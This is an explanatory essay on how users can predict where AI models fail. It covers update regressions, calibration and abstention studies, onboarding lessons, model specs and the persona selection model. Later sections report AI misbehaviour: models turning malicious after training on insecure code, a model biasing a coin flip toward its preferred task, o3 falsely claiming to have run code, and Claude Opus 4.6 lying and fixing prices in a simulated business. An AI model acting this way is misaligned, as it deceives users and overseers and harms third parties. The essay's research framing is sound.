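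Users can't assume that new failures will be on tasks where the old version was unsure. On the multiple-choice exam, the old version's confidence predicted fairly well which right answers would become wrong after an update, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.84. On one set of programming problems, the AUCs were 0.44 to 0.64, which is close to guessing, although only 10 to 17 right answers became wrong in each update.

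Nobody appears to have published similar measurements for the largest current models on the tasks people ordinarily give them. These models make fewer errors, which limits how many tasks an update can break. The negative flip rate can't exceed the new version's error rate, so a new version that is 99% accurate can break at most 1% of tasks.

### Pinning, retirement and release notes

Developers can also protect users without changing how they train a model. Companies that sell access to models for use in other software generally let customers *pin* a dated version, or keep using it after a newer one comes out. Pinning preserves the model's boundary until the company retires that version, though the software around the model can still change. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic announce retirement dates in advance, which gives customers time to run the old and new versions on the same tasks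 and look for negative flips. People who use a chat app usually have less control and may not know which version they are using.

Going back to an old version can break more than the update did. Yu and colleagues found that moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 broke 6.7% of grades, but moving back broke 21.8%, because the old version failed in most of the cases where the new one succeeded. They warn customers about this because companies often cut the price of older models.

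Sheng and Lu tested software that sends the riskiest 10% of requests to the old version and the rest to the new one. In three trials, this fixed 27% to 31% of negative flips. But it also lost some of the new version's right answers, and overall accuracy clearly improved in only one trial, by 1.8 points. They picked the risk signals after seeing the results, so a company choosing them in advance would probably do worse.

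Developers could use release notes to tell users which tasks have become less reliable, but only if they can describe the failures simply. Yu and colleagues had a Gemini model classify thousands of regressions between versions of Gemini Flash. Nearly a third of the regressions under the simpler instructions occurred because Flash gave too much weight to one keyword or detail. A warning about this would help someone who checks grades, though it wouldn't cover the other two-thirds. If the notes report only a higher average score, users can't tell which of their habits are out of date.

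### Does compatibility hold back progress?

When models are improving quickly, it can seem wasteful to make a new version resemble an old one, since most changes may be improvements and new users have no old habits to protect. In one of Sheng and Lu's cases, Google's Gemma 2 solved 35.6 percentage points more of the school math problems than Gemma 1.1 did. It failed 32 problems that Gemma 1.1 had solved, and solved roughly 500 that Gemma 1.1 had failed. The user who loses most from such an update may be someone who still doesn't give the model math problems because the old version was bad at them.

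The two kinds of harm can be compared directly. As in the break-even formula, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c and an undelegated task earns 0. Suppose the new version breaks n tasks that the user trusts and fixes s tasks that the user avoids. If the user keeps acting on the old boundary, the new failures cost n(1 + c), and the unnoticed abilities are a missed gain of s. The failures matter more when

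c > s/n − 1

In the example with 10 broken tasks and 15 fixed ones, this is true if the harm from an error is more than half the benefit of a right answer. The threshold is about 0.9 times the benefit for the Gemini Flash Lite update and about 15 times for the Gemma update. A developer has a strong reason to prevent new failures when an update modestly improves a tool used for medical advice, and a much weaker one when an update greatly improves a tool that suggests pet names.

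The balance shifts if nobody else can do the tasks the user avoids. If leaving a task undone counts as a loss of 2, the user misses a gain of 3 for each unnoticed ability. When an error counts as a loss of 4, the example's 10 new failures lose the user 50 and its 15 unnoticed abilities lose 45, so the two harms are almost equal.

Unnoticed abilities can also do harm for longer than new failures because of the abstention trap, in which people get no results from tasks they never delegate. With the Marvin payoffs, the new failures cost the example's expert 200 cents per 100 tasks, while the unnoticed abilities cost her 60 cents in missed earnings. If she corrects for the failures after 100 tasks but never discovers the abilities, her missed earnings exceed her losses from the failures after about 330 tasks. The failures can do harm for just as long where people don't find out about errors.

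If users haven't noticed what a new version can do, developers can tell them without giving up any accuracy. Training the new version to avoid new failures may make it less capable for everyone, including people who never used the old one. Pinning avoids this by letting users choose when to switch versions. A hospital can keep the old version until it has tested the new one on its own cases, while someone who uses the model to draft emails can switch on the first day.

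## Warning users or teaching them instead of reshaping the model

Training a model for a learnable boundary may lower its accuracy, and a later update may move the boundary anyway. A developer could instead leave the boundary as it is and tell users about it. The system could warn users when it is likely to fail, by stating its confidence in each answer or by *abstaining* (declining to answer). Alternatively, researchers could find out where the system fails and teach users the patterns before they start using it.

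### Why models guess

The tests that developers use to compare models may discourage warnings. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a better expected score than abstaining, so a model that guesses when unsure will rank above an otherwise identical model that declines. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers this way. The tenth used a ten-point scale but could still score "I don't know" below an answer containing made-up facts.

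Developers train models to do well on these benchmarks, so the models behave like students who guess in an exam. Asking the models not to guess may not help. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

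p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, t, so the model should answer only then. At a threshold of 80%, the penalty is 4, so a wrong answer loses four times what a correct one gains, as in the Marvin game. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to adopt this rule, because a separate test of made-up answers would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

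Better incentives would help only if models could follow the rule, and so far they follow it poorly. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that Kalai's team tested four frontier models with stated thresholds in 2026. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

Moon's own experiments used 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the wording affected the rate far more than the threshold did. The threshold made little difference even when Moon gave the models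 the probability that their answer was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers. A developer who saw only the 91% figure might conclude that such a model was being careful, but it would have declined about as often if errors had hardly mattered.

### How well models know when they are wrong

A system that states its confidence lets users decide how much confidence they need before relying on an answer, since they know how serious an error would be. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. The questions covered physical scenarios, calculations, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts unavailable to the models, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

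Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25%. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test. So a user who switches between two models, even from the same company, can't assume that "90% sure" means the same thing in both.

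The best scores also depend a lot on accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, so stating 82.7% confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.143. Measured against that baseline, the model's stated confidence has a skill score of 0.28. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, was less accurate at 70.5% but had a Brier score of 0.105, which is a skill score of 0.50. By this measure, the volunteer was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Part of the gap comes from the unknowable questions, where the models tended to state 25% but guessed right far more often. The comparison also includes only one person, and the questions were chosen to expose bad calibration. None of the 15 models belongs to the generation that led the field in late 2026.

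### What people do with a warning

An informative warning helps only if people respond to it well. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked participants to decide whether blurred road photos contained a traffic light. Participants who saw an image model's answer and its confidence were right 77.2% of the time, compared with 78.5% for people working alone and 79.0% for the model alone. Seeing the confidence figure was evidently not enough for people to combine the model's judgment with their own, though the experiment did not test showing the answer without the figure.

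The researchers also tried advising people to use or ignore the AI on particular items. On the photos, accuracy was 81.4% with this advice. On exam questions with GPT-3.5, accuracy was 69.8% with the advice and 75.0% without it, and people took about six seconds longer per question with the advice. Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Mozannar and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people predicted others' incomes more accurately when they saw estimates of both the AI's and their own chance of being right. Showing both estimates might work better because the user's decision depends on both.

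In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested warnings based on an AI's known weaknesses. Each warning was a *behavior description*, a short statement of how the AI performs on one kind of item, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The 225 participants spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. They worked without AI, with a simulated AI, or with the same AI plus behavior descriptions. The AI was right on 95% of ordinary items, but on only 40% of items in one weak group and 20% in another. The descriptions appeared next to items in those two groups.

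Participants who had the AI with descriptions were more accurate than people without AI on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images. They were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI without descriptions on any of the three tasks. The descriptions helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker. People could tell them apart unaided but did worse when they saw the AI's wrong answers, and the descriptions brought their accuracy back up.

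In the review task, the AI was right about only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Each review was either genuine or fake, so participants could have been right about 80% of these by reversing the AI's answer. Yet the descriptions didn't significantly improve accuracy on them. Apparently few people thought to reverse the answers, though with about 25 people per condition and five such reviews each, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

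Participants also seemed to rely more on the AI when an item had no description. This was sensible in the experiment, because the AI was nearly always right on those items. The same reliance would be dangerous with a warning system that missed many failures, since users would take the absence of a warning as a sign that the answer was safe.

### Missed failures and long tasks

A warning system also has a competence boundary. Suppose an AI fails on 20 tasks in 100, and warns about 15 of those failures and 5 tasks it would have got right. With the Marvin game's payoffs, a user who delegates everything earns nothing. A user who obeys the warnings delegates 80 tasks, of which 75 succeed, and earns 220 cents. The five missed failures cost 80 cents. If those five were the only tasks involving tables, the user could learn to avoid tables and earn 300 cents. If nothing distinguished them, the user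 would have to accept the losses. If each wrong answer cost 80 cents instead of 16, a user who relied on the warnings alone would lose 100 cents overall. For high-stakes work, the failures a warning system misses therefore need to follow a pattern users can learn.

For long tasks, users also need a confidence estimate before the work begins. A low-confidence answer to a trivia question wastes a few seconds, but an AI agent that reports low confidence after three hours on a software project has wasted all that time.

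*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested such estimates on tasks that AI agents do by typing commands into a computer, such as repairing code or configuring a server. Each model read the task description and estimated its chance of success before starting. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

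On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 72.8% of attempts, and its estimates had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). A user who assumed a 72.8% chance of success for every task would have scored about 0.20. Subtracting 13 percentage points from each estimate would have improved the model's score only to about 0.19. Even with that correction, its estimates would have been barely more useful than its average success rate for deciding which of these tasks to delegate. Suvarna and colleagues tested no closed frontier models, which may do better. A separate assessor could also supply the estimates, though earlier assessors were only moderately accurate.

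### Lessons before use

Teaching avoids the timing problem because people learn where a system fails before they give it any input. In earlier work that Mozannar and colleagues describe, participants tried to work out an AI's strengths and weaknesses from examples and write them down. Only half described the patterns correctly, and those who did made significantly better decisions. The 2023 study therefore automated the descriptions.

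Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, divide this method into four stages:

1. *Sort the results.* Researchers choose a model and a set of tasks and separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Mozannar and colleagues also recorded how people did on the tasks alone and when they chose to use the AI's answer.
2. *Find and describe patterns.* A program groups similar tasks and looks for groups where people should change how much they rely on the AI. A language model describes each group, then revises the description after seeing tasks that it wrongly includes or leaves out. One description began as a highway at night and ended up specifying that the road was uncongested.
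3. *Teach the patterns.* Participants try an example from each group, find out whether they and the AI were right, and then read the description and the advice. They repeat the lessons they got wrong.
4. *Test the result.* Mozannar and colleagues measured how often people using the AI gave the right final answer.

On the traffic-light photos, the lessons raised accuracy from 77.2% to 82.6%, which was higher than either the people or the image model achieved alone. All participants, including those without lessons, had seen a card listing the model's accuracy on several kinds of photo, such as 62% on photos with one to four traffic lights. That figure is hard to use when the task is to work out whether the photo contains a traffic light, because a pattern has to involve something the user can see before knowing the answer.

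The lessons made no difference when people answered MMLU exam questions with GPT-3.5's help. People scored 75.0% with the AI but no lessons, and 74.4% with both. People alone scored 52.8% and the AI alone scored 72.9%, so many people could have recognized that the AI would get a question wrong and still not known the answer. Mozannar and colleagues also note that GPT-3.5's explanations often included expressions of uncertainty, which may have already warned people.

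### Which patterns are worth teaching?

Stringham and colleagues tried to find out which stage had failed. They began by asking whether language models' errors form patterns worth teaching at all. For a group of tasks G, let W be all the tasks the model gets wrong and R all those it gets right. The researchers use two measures:

coverage = (tasks in both G and W) / (tasks in W)

error ratio = (tasks in both G and W) / (tasks in both G and R)

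*Coverage* is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. For system A, tables have 100% coverage and an infinite error ratio. For system B, which fails at random on 20% of tasks, every large group has an error ratio of about 0.25, so no group stands out.

The researchers counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least a third of its tasks wrong. The right cutoff depends on how much harm errors do. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses c, delegating a group of tasks loses more than it earns when the group's error ratio is above 1/c. A cutoff of 0.5 suits a user for whom an error does twice as much harm as a right answer does good. With the Marvin game's payoffs, the cutoff would be 0.25.

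They applied this test to 4,900 school math problems, grouped by the skill each required. GPT-3.5 had five groups above the cutoff, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. They left out one skill with 0% accuracy, which would have been the easiest pattern to teach if those failures were genuine.

Part of the drop from five groups to one comes simply from the model making fewer errors, and doesn't show that the remaining errors are harder to teach. Suppose a model gets 40% of fraction problems wrong, an error ratio of 0.67. If a new version makes half as many errors on every kind of problem, its error ratio on fractions falls to 0.25, below the cutoff, even though fractions account for the same share of its errors as before. Most users would no longer gain by avoiding fractions, but someone for whom errors are ten times as harmful as right answers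 are useful should still avoid them, and needs the lesson as much as before.

In the same comparison, even a user who was taught GPT-4o's one pattern and learned it perfectly would avoid only about a ninth of its errors. Sorting the problems differently, for example by length or wording, might have revealed larger groups. Tests of 2026 models suggest that teachable weaknesses still exist but vary greatly in kind. On Humanity's First Exam, visual perception had high coverage but a low error ratio for the best models. Tracing lines through pictures had a very high error ratio for GPT-5.5, so a warning about it would have been easy to teach as long as the weakness lasted.

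The next stage, describing the patterns automatically, worked poorly. Stringham and colleagues treated the groups above the cutoff as the correct patterns and had a language model rate how well automatic descriptions matched them, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The method from the 2023 study averaged between 2.4 and 3.3, depending on the model and the tasks. Showing GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better, with averages from 2.2 to 4.5. Patterns were no easier to describe when there were fewer of them. Descriptions rated 3 often left out something important, so participants in the 2023 study may have learned inaccurate lessons.

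### Testing people before and after

Stringham and colleagues also changed the final test to measure whether people could tell when to use the AI, rather than how many answers they got right. People can judge this without knowing the answer. Twenty participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, judged 20 questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses from the 2023 study and judged the same 20 questions again.

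Eighteen of the 20 improved. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.88, meaning that the average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider large. But the results varied widely by subject:

| Type of question | Accuracy before teaching | Accuracy after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Matched none of the taught patterns | 0.00 | 0.63 |
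| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Participants did worse on subjects where they seem to have applied a description that didn't fit. On moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from about two-thirds to nearly zero. A vague lesson can therefore do more harm than no lesson, because people act on it confidently and all make the same mistake.

The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The large gain on questions that matched none of the taught patterns makes this harder to rule out. Participants may have learned to trust the AI whenever no known weakness applied, or they may have become more willing to use it for reasons unrelated to the lessons. Adding a second group that reread general information about the AI between the two rounds, or using new questions in the second round, would help separate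 these explanations.

The participants were also unusually cooperative. In a pilot study with six paid online workers, some gave nonsensical reasons for their choices, and even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers believed that only two of the six had understood the task. Ordinary users, who can skip an introduction with one click, may learn less.

Even if the improvement is real, it doesn't contradict the earlier failure on MMLU, because people can learn when an AI is likely to be wrong and still have no better way to get the answer. Teaching them this helps when they can do the task themselves, ask someone else or safely leave it undone.

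### Failures that users don't report

Conversation records suggest that people often don't discover failures in ordinary use, or at least give no sign of it, which makes lessons more important. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. It found some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Some users accepted a confident wrong answer, and others received a plausible reply to a question they hadn't asked.

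The 79% overstates how often people were fooled. Most conversations had only one message from the user, and someone who saw that an answer was useless and closed the window would count as giving no sign. In longer conversations, users gave no sign in 50% of failures. An AI model assigned the labels, although a second model agreed with about 94% of them.

Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the original prompts to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the vast majority of the remaining ones were still invisible by the same definition. This is good evidence that failures have become rarer. But we can learn almost nothing from it about how often people notice failures, because no user read the new answers and so nobody could have objected to them.

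In a second study, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) compared users with different levels of skill in working with AI. The most skilled users had failures in more of their conversations than the least skilled (64% against 24%), partly because they attempted harder tasks. But 59% of the most skilled users' failures were visible, 22% were invisible, and the rest were a mixture. For the least skilled, 12% were visible and 86% were invisible. Multiplying the invisible shares by the failure rates gives invisible failures in about 14% of the most skilled users' conversations and about 21% of the least skilled users'.

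The link between users' skill and visible failures is partly true by definition, because a model rated users' skill by behavior such as questioning and refining the AI's answers, which also makes failures visible. Skill still predicted visible failures after the researchers controlled for the length of the conversation and the difficulty of the task. It would take an experiment to find out whether training people to question answers helps them catch more failures.

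Users learn more slowly from experience when they don't notice failures. If a system fails on one task in a hundred, a user who notices only one failure in five would need about 4,500 tasks to see nine failures, instead of the 900 or so needed by a user who notices every failure.

### When a warning or a lesson is enough

A warning can replace a learnable boundary when the system has information the user lacks. If the doctor's classifier reported low confidence for exactly the patients whose abnormal test result the doctor hadn't seen, the doctor could use the classifier safely without learning any rule. This works because the advice arrives within seconds and the doctor can examine the patient instead. It would not work for system B, whose failures are random and which cannot predict them.

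Teaching works only if the boundary has some regularity. It can save users the time and money they would otherwise spend discovering the pattern through experience. System A's users could learn from one sentence about tables what they might otherwise take weeks to find out. But someone has to be able to write that sentence, and users have to recognize the tasks it describes. Cabrera and colleagues recommend keeping descriptions short and limiting them to common or serious failures, which is much easier if the boundary is parsimonious. Descriptions also go out of date when the model changes, although a developer can rewrite them far more quickly than users can relearn a boundary by trial and error.

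Cabrera and colleagues see behavior descriptions as a stopgap while developers work on the failures, since fixing one weakness can create another and new training data may be expensive. Training for a more regular boundary would make these descriptions more useful, because each one would cover more of the failures. Users need the descriptions most for long tasks whose results are hard to check. A programmer can often test whether a small change works, whatever the shape of the boundary, but someone who asks an agent to spend a day reviewing contracts needs to know beforehand which kinds of clause it tends to miss.

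## Consistent character and predictable competence

An agent reviewing contracts will eventually reach a clause it can't interpret. It might stop and ask, guess and mark the guess as doubtful, or guess and carry on without comment. Its choice depends on its *character*, the stable dispositions it shows across situations. A user who knows that character can plan around it. But knowing that an agent asks when it is unsure doesn't tell the user which clauses it will misread without doubting its reading. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents about the character they want their models to have, so it matters whether a predictable character makes competence easier to predict.

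### What a model will do and what it can do

Whether a user gets a right answer depends on both disposition and competence:

P(right answer) = P(the model answers) × P(the answer is right, if it answers)

The first factor is mostly about disposition, and the second is mostly about competence. Someone can know one perfectly and know nothing about the other.

Suppose two models handle tax questions. The first answers all of them and gets a random 60% right. The second refuses a random 40% and gets the rest right. Each gives a right answer 60% of the time, so the best possible Brier score for predicting whether it will is 0.24 for both. But with the Marvin game's payoffs, the first model loses its user an average of 4 cents per question, while the second earns its user 2.4 cents. The user sees a refusal immediately and can go elsewhere, so a measure that counts refusals and errors as the same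 kind of failure hides an important difference.

The second model's competence is perfectly predictable, but its refusals follow no pattern a user could find. On a long task, such a refusal could waste hours. Users also learn from these refusals to reword the request and try again, and they will do the same when a refusal marks a real limit.

A model can also behave completely consistently while giving users no information about what it can do. The simplest example is a model that adds "I may be wrong" to every answer. A less obvious example is a model that gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong and flags exactly 20, always in the same words. Suppose a user accepts only the unflagged answers, earning 4 cents for each right one and losing 16 cents for each wrong one. If 16 of the wrong answers are flagged, the user earns 240 cents. If the flags are random, they catch 4 of the wrong answers on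 average, and the user earns nothing on average. Users who never check the answers would see the same modest, honest character in both cases.

The version with random flags may still be honest. It may report doubt whenever its internal estimate of success is low, but that estimate may be inaccurate. Training a model to be honest doesn't improve that estimate.

### What the published documents cover

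Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats poor self-knowledge as a safety problem. Anthropic attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe or insufficiently beneficial AI to models that have harmful values, limited knowledge (including of themselves) or a lack of wisdom.

The constitution contrasts clear rules with good judgment applied to each case as ways of guiding a model. It emphasizes character, though Anthropic grants that rules offer "more up-front transparency and predictability", make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate.

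OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists three tests of whether the Spec succeeds, one of which is whether people can form accurate expectations of how OpenAI's models behave. The Spec contains hard rules, which users can't override, and defaults, which they can. Some defaults, such as tone, can shift with the context of a conversation, but others, such as truthfulness, should change only when someone explicitly asks, because OpenAI regards them as "anchors for trust and predictability". By design, then, a change in the model's tone shouldn't signal a change in its truthfulness.

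OpenAI has recently given more attention to models' limits. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 revision of its Model Spec added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The October revision reorganized the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

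The same revision also blurred the line between disposition and competence. The version published a year earlier (OpenAI, 2025) listed three sources of risk: misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. For execution errors, it recommended expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new list combines misaligned goals and execution errors under failures that originate with the model, and would have kept them separate. Users also have a reason to want them separate, since a model that deletes the wrong file after misreading an instruction needs different handling from one that deletes files without regard for whether it should.

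These documents describe intended behavior, so a user who has read one still won't know whether the model can reconcile two spreadsheets. They also don't guarantee that behavior. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe how its models should behave up to three months in the future, and it acknowledges that its current models don't fully match it. Training can lag behind the text or teach something that contradicts it, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new setting.

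### Rules that users can look up

One of OpenAI's examples shows why a model's behavior can be easier to predict from a rule than from a trait. A user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Spec, the model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it first asks the user to justify the business ethically. Someone who knew only that the model was "ethical" could reasonably expect either response, but reading the example would let them predict the correct one.

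OpenAI argues that greater intelligence won't remove this ambiguity, because people disagree about the trade-offs involved in being "helpful and safe". It considers a rule good if one reader can write a response to a realistic prompt and another can tell whether that response is allowed. Written rules also make responses to similar prompts more consistent and let people tell intended behavior from bugs.

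Rules can also save users a lot of observation. If a user has seen an agent take ten irreversible actions and ask for permission before each one, the agent could still fail to ask up to 26% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. Seeing it ask before a hundred such actions would lower that limit to about 3%, but few people will see that many. Users can learn what to expect from a published rule on the first day, provided the developer has tested whether the model follows it.

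Mowshowitz quotes one such rule from the October Spec, under which the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. Without this rule, a user would have to predict how the model would weigh the evidence about whether its surroundings were real.

### Character where the rules run out

No list of rules covers everything that people ask an assistant to do. In a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that only follows instructions literally fails in cases users didn't anticipate, which is where they most need it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives this as a reason for the revision, since models that take more consequential actions need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. People already rely on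 character in this way with colleagues. Someone who knows that a colleague is careful can give her an unfamiliar job and expect her to check before she throws anything away.

However, the prediction is only as precise as the trait. In another example from the new Spec, a user is about to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret it, but should leave the decision to the user. Someone who knew only that the model "cares" might expect it to hold the email back, while someone who knew only that it "respects autonomy" might expect it to send the email without comment. To predict what the model will do, users need to know which trait takes priority when two conflict.

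Rules have trouble with the same cases. Mowshowitz notes that the Spec's five values frequently conflict, and he criticizes many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so neither the model nor the reader can learn from them what to do in a hard case. He still considers the document a set of rules and thinks its contrast with the constitution has, if anything, grown.

Whether to rely on a rule or on the model's character depends partly on how much users lose when they guess wrong. For the few actions that could do serious damage, such as deleting records or sending money, a rule is worth having even if it is sometimes clumsy, because people can count on it without knowing the model well. A steady character is more useful for the thousands of small choices in drafting a report, because nobody would read the rules for them.

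### The persona selection model

The case for character assumes that a model's dispositions are connected, so that a person who has seen some of them can infer others. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a reason they might be. During *pre-training*, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. To continue a story about two people competing for the same job, it has to represent what each of them wants and knows, so it learns to simulate many kinds of characters, or *personas*. During *post-training*, developers adjust how the model continues the assistant's side of a conversation. On this theory, post-training refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

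The theory suggests that we can predict the effects of training on a prompt and response by asking what sort of character would respond that way. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. Consistent with this, when researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, the models surprisingly began to express a desire to harm people. If a person secretly sabotaged code, we would suspect malice in other areas too. The broader change didn't occur when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, since writing it on request is no sign of malice.

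If this is right, developers can't always change one habit without affecting others. Suppose a company wants a model to keep its operating instructions confidential. Marks and colleagues predict that training it to claim ignorance of them would make the Assistant more likely to lie in general, while training it to reply that it can't share them would not. This matters for competence because "I don't know" helps a user decide what to delegate only if that answer is honest.

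Dispositions can also show up in places where nobody trained them. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide whether the model had to solve a dice problem or write a program for poisoning a city's water. When the model continued the message, it wrote heads, which meant the dice problem, 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it consistently favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Before post-training, the model usually gave the two outcomes about equal odds.

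The theory is much less useful for predicting competence. It predicts human-like intentions, but the model's abilities limit how well it carries them out. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author. If a character in a story states that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the right temperature. They attribute famous errors, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", to the model's own lack of knowledge. This is plausible, but it explains the errors only after they are known. Almost any error would fit an account that attributes human-like behavior to the persona and strange mistakes to limited ability, so users can't rely on it to predict which question will produce the next one.

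Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the theory explains. In one hypothetical case, a model has learned two personas, one with knowledge up to 2025 and one with knowledge only up to 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, and it learns to switch to the second persona whenever the subject comes up. Neither persona lies, but the user gets a false picture of what the system knows, and understanding the persona that usually answers wouldn't reveal the switch.

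### Whether character teaches users about competence

Some failures come from a model's character, and users who know that character can anticipate them. Hallucination is partly such a failure, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge could decline to answer. Marks and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues, who found patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery and hallucination. Strengthening one of these patterns produces the behavior. If hallucination works like a trait, developers may be able to reduce it across many subjects at once, and users who learn that a model seldom invents sources in one field would have some reason to expect the same in another. Miscounting the letters in a word is different, because caution would not enable the model to count them.

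A steady character can also help users notice problems during a task. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and Marks and colleagues report that this seemed to coincide with worse reasoning. Someone watching could have taken the panic as a sign to step in. Similarly, a system that consistently flags doubt gives users a signal they can learn to interpret, as long as the flags correlate with real errors.

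An honest character can help users delegate only if the model's manner varies with its chance of being right. A model that always sounds calm and articulate has a consistent manner, but it lacks the hesitation that might otherwise warn a listener. In the experiment with Boston consultants, graders found the AI-assisted recommendations more persuasive even when they were wrong. Developers should therefore make the same character sound less sure of a shaky answer than of a solid one, rather than aim for a uniform tone.

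A human-like manner may also do harm by leading people to expect human abilities, a form of the projection that Dreyfuss and Raux studied. In their experiment with blue and green math problems, more participants used the AI for everything when the researchers presented it as a chatbot instead of a black box, although its accuracy was the same. The mistake did little harm in this game, since with equal numbers of each color, using the AI for everything gets 66% of problems right and the best policy gets 72%. The chatbot version added both a name and typed-out answers, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and the researchers didn't vary warmth or confidence.

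Human-like characters sometimes make false statements about their own abilities. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that ran a vending machine business and told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. That claim is unlikely to mislead anyone, but OpenAI's o3 sometimes reported running code on its own laptop, and a programmer could easily believe that the code had been tested. Such a report would be good evidence from a human colleague known to be honest, whereas o3 produced it by imitating how people talk about their work.

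An experiment could separate knowing a model's character from knowing its competence. One group of users would read an accurate description of the model's character, another would study 20 of its answers marked right or wrong, and a third would get neither. All three would then predict, for new tasks, whether the model would answer, ask or refuse, and whether any answer would be right. If knowing the character helps people predict competence, the first group should beat the third on both predictions. If it only makes people feel that they know the model, the first group would be more confident than the third but no better at predicting whether answers would be right.

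### How steady character is in practice

A disposition that users can recognize is useful only if it persists. Lu and colleagues, as summarized by Marks and colleagues, found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how closely a model resembles its usual Assistant persona. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, pushed models away from that persona and made them behave less like an assistant. So users can't assume that a habit they have seen in short, businesslike exchanges will persist in a long, personal one. Character can also break down entirely. When researchers asked models to repeat a single word many times, some eventually produced text resembling their training documents.

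A trait such as honesty can apply in fewer situations than its name suggests. When testers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a simulated business and maximize its profits, it lied in negotiations and fixed prices with other sellers. A user who had found it honest in conversation would have had little reason to expect this. Traits have limits, as competence does, and people can misjudge those limits from a few examples.

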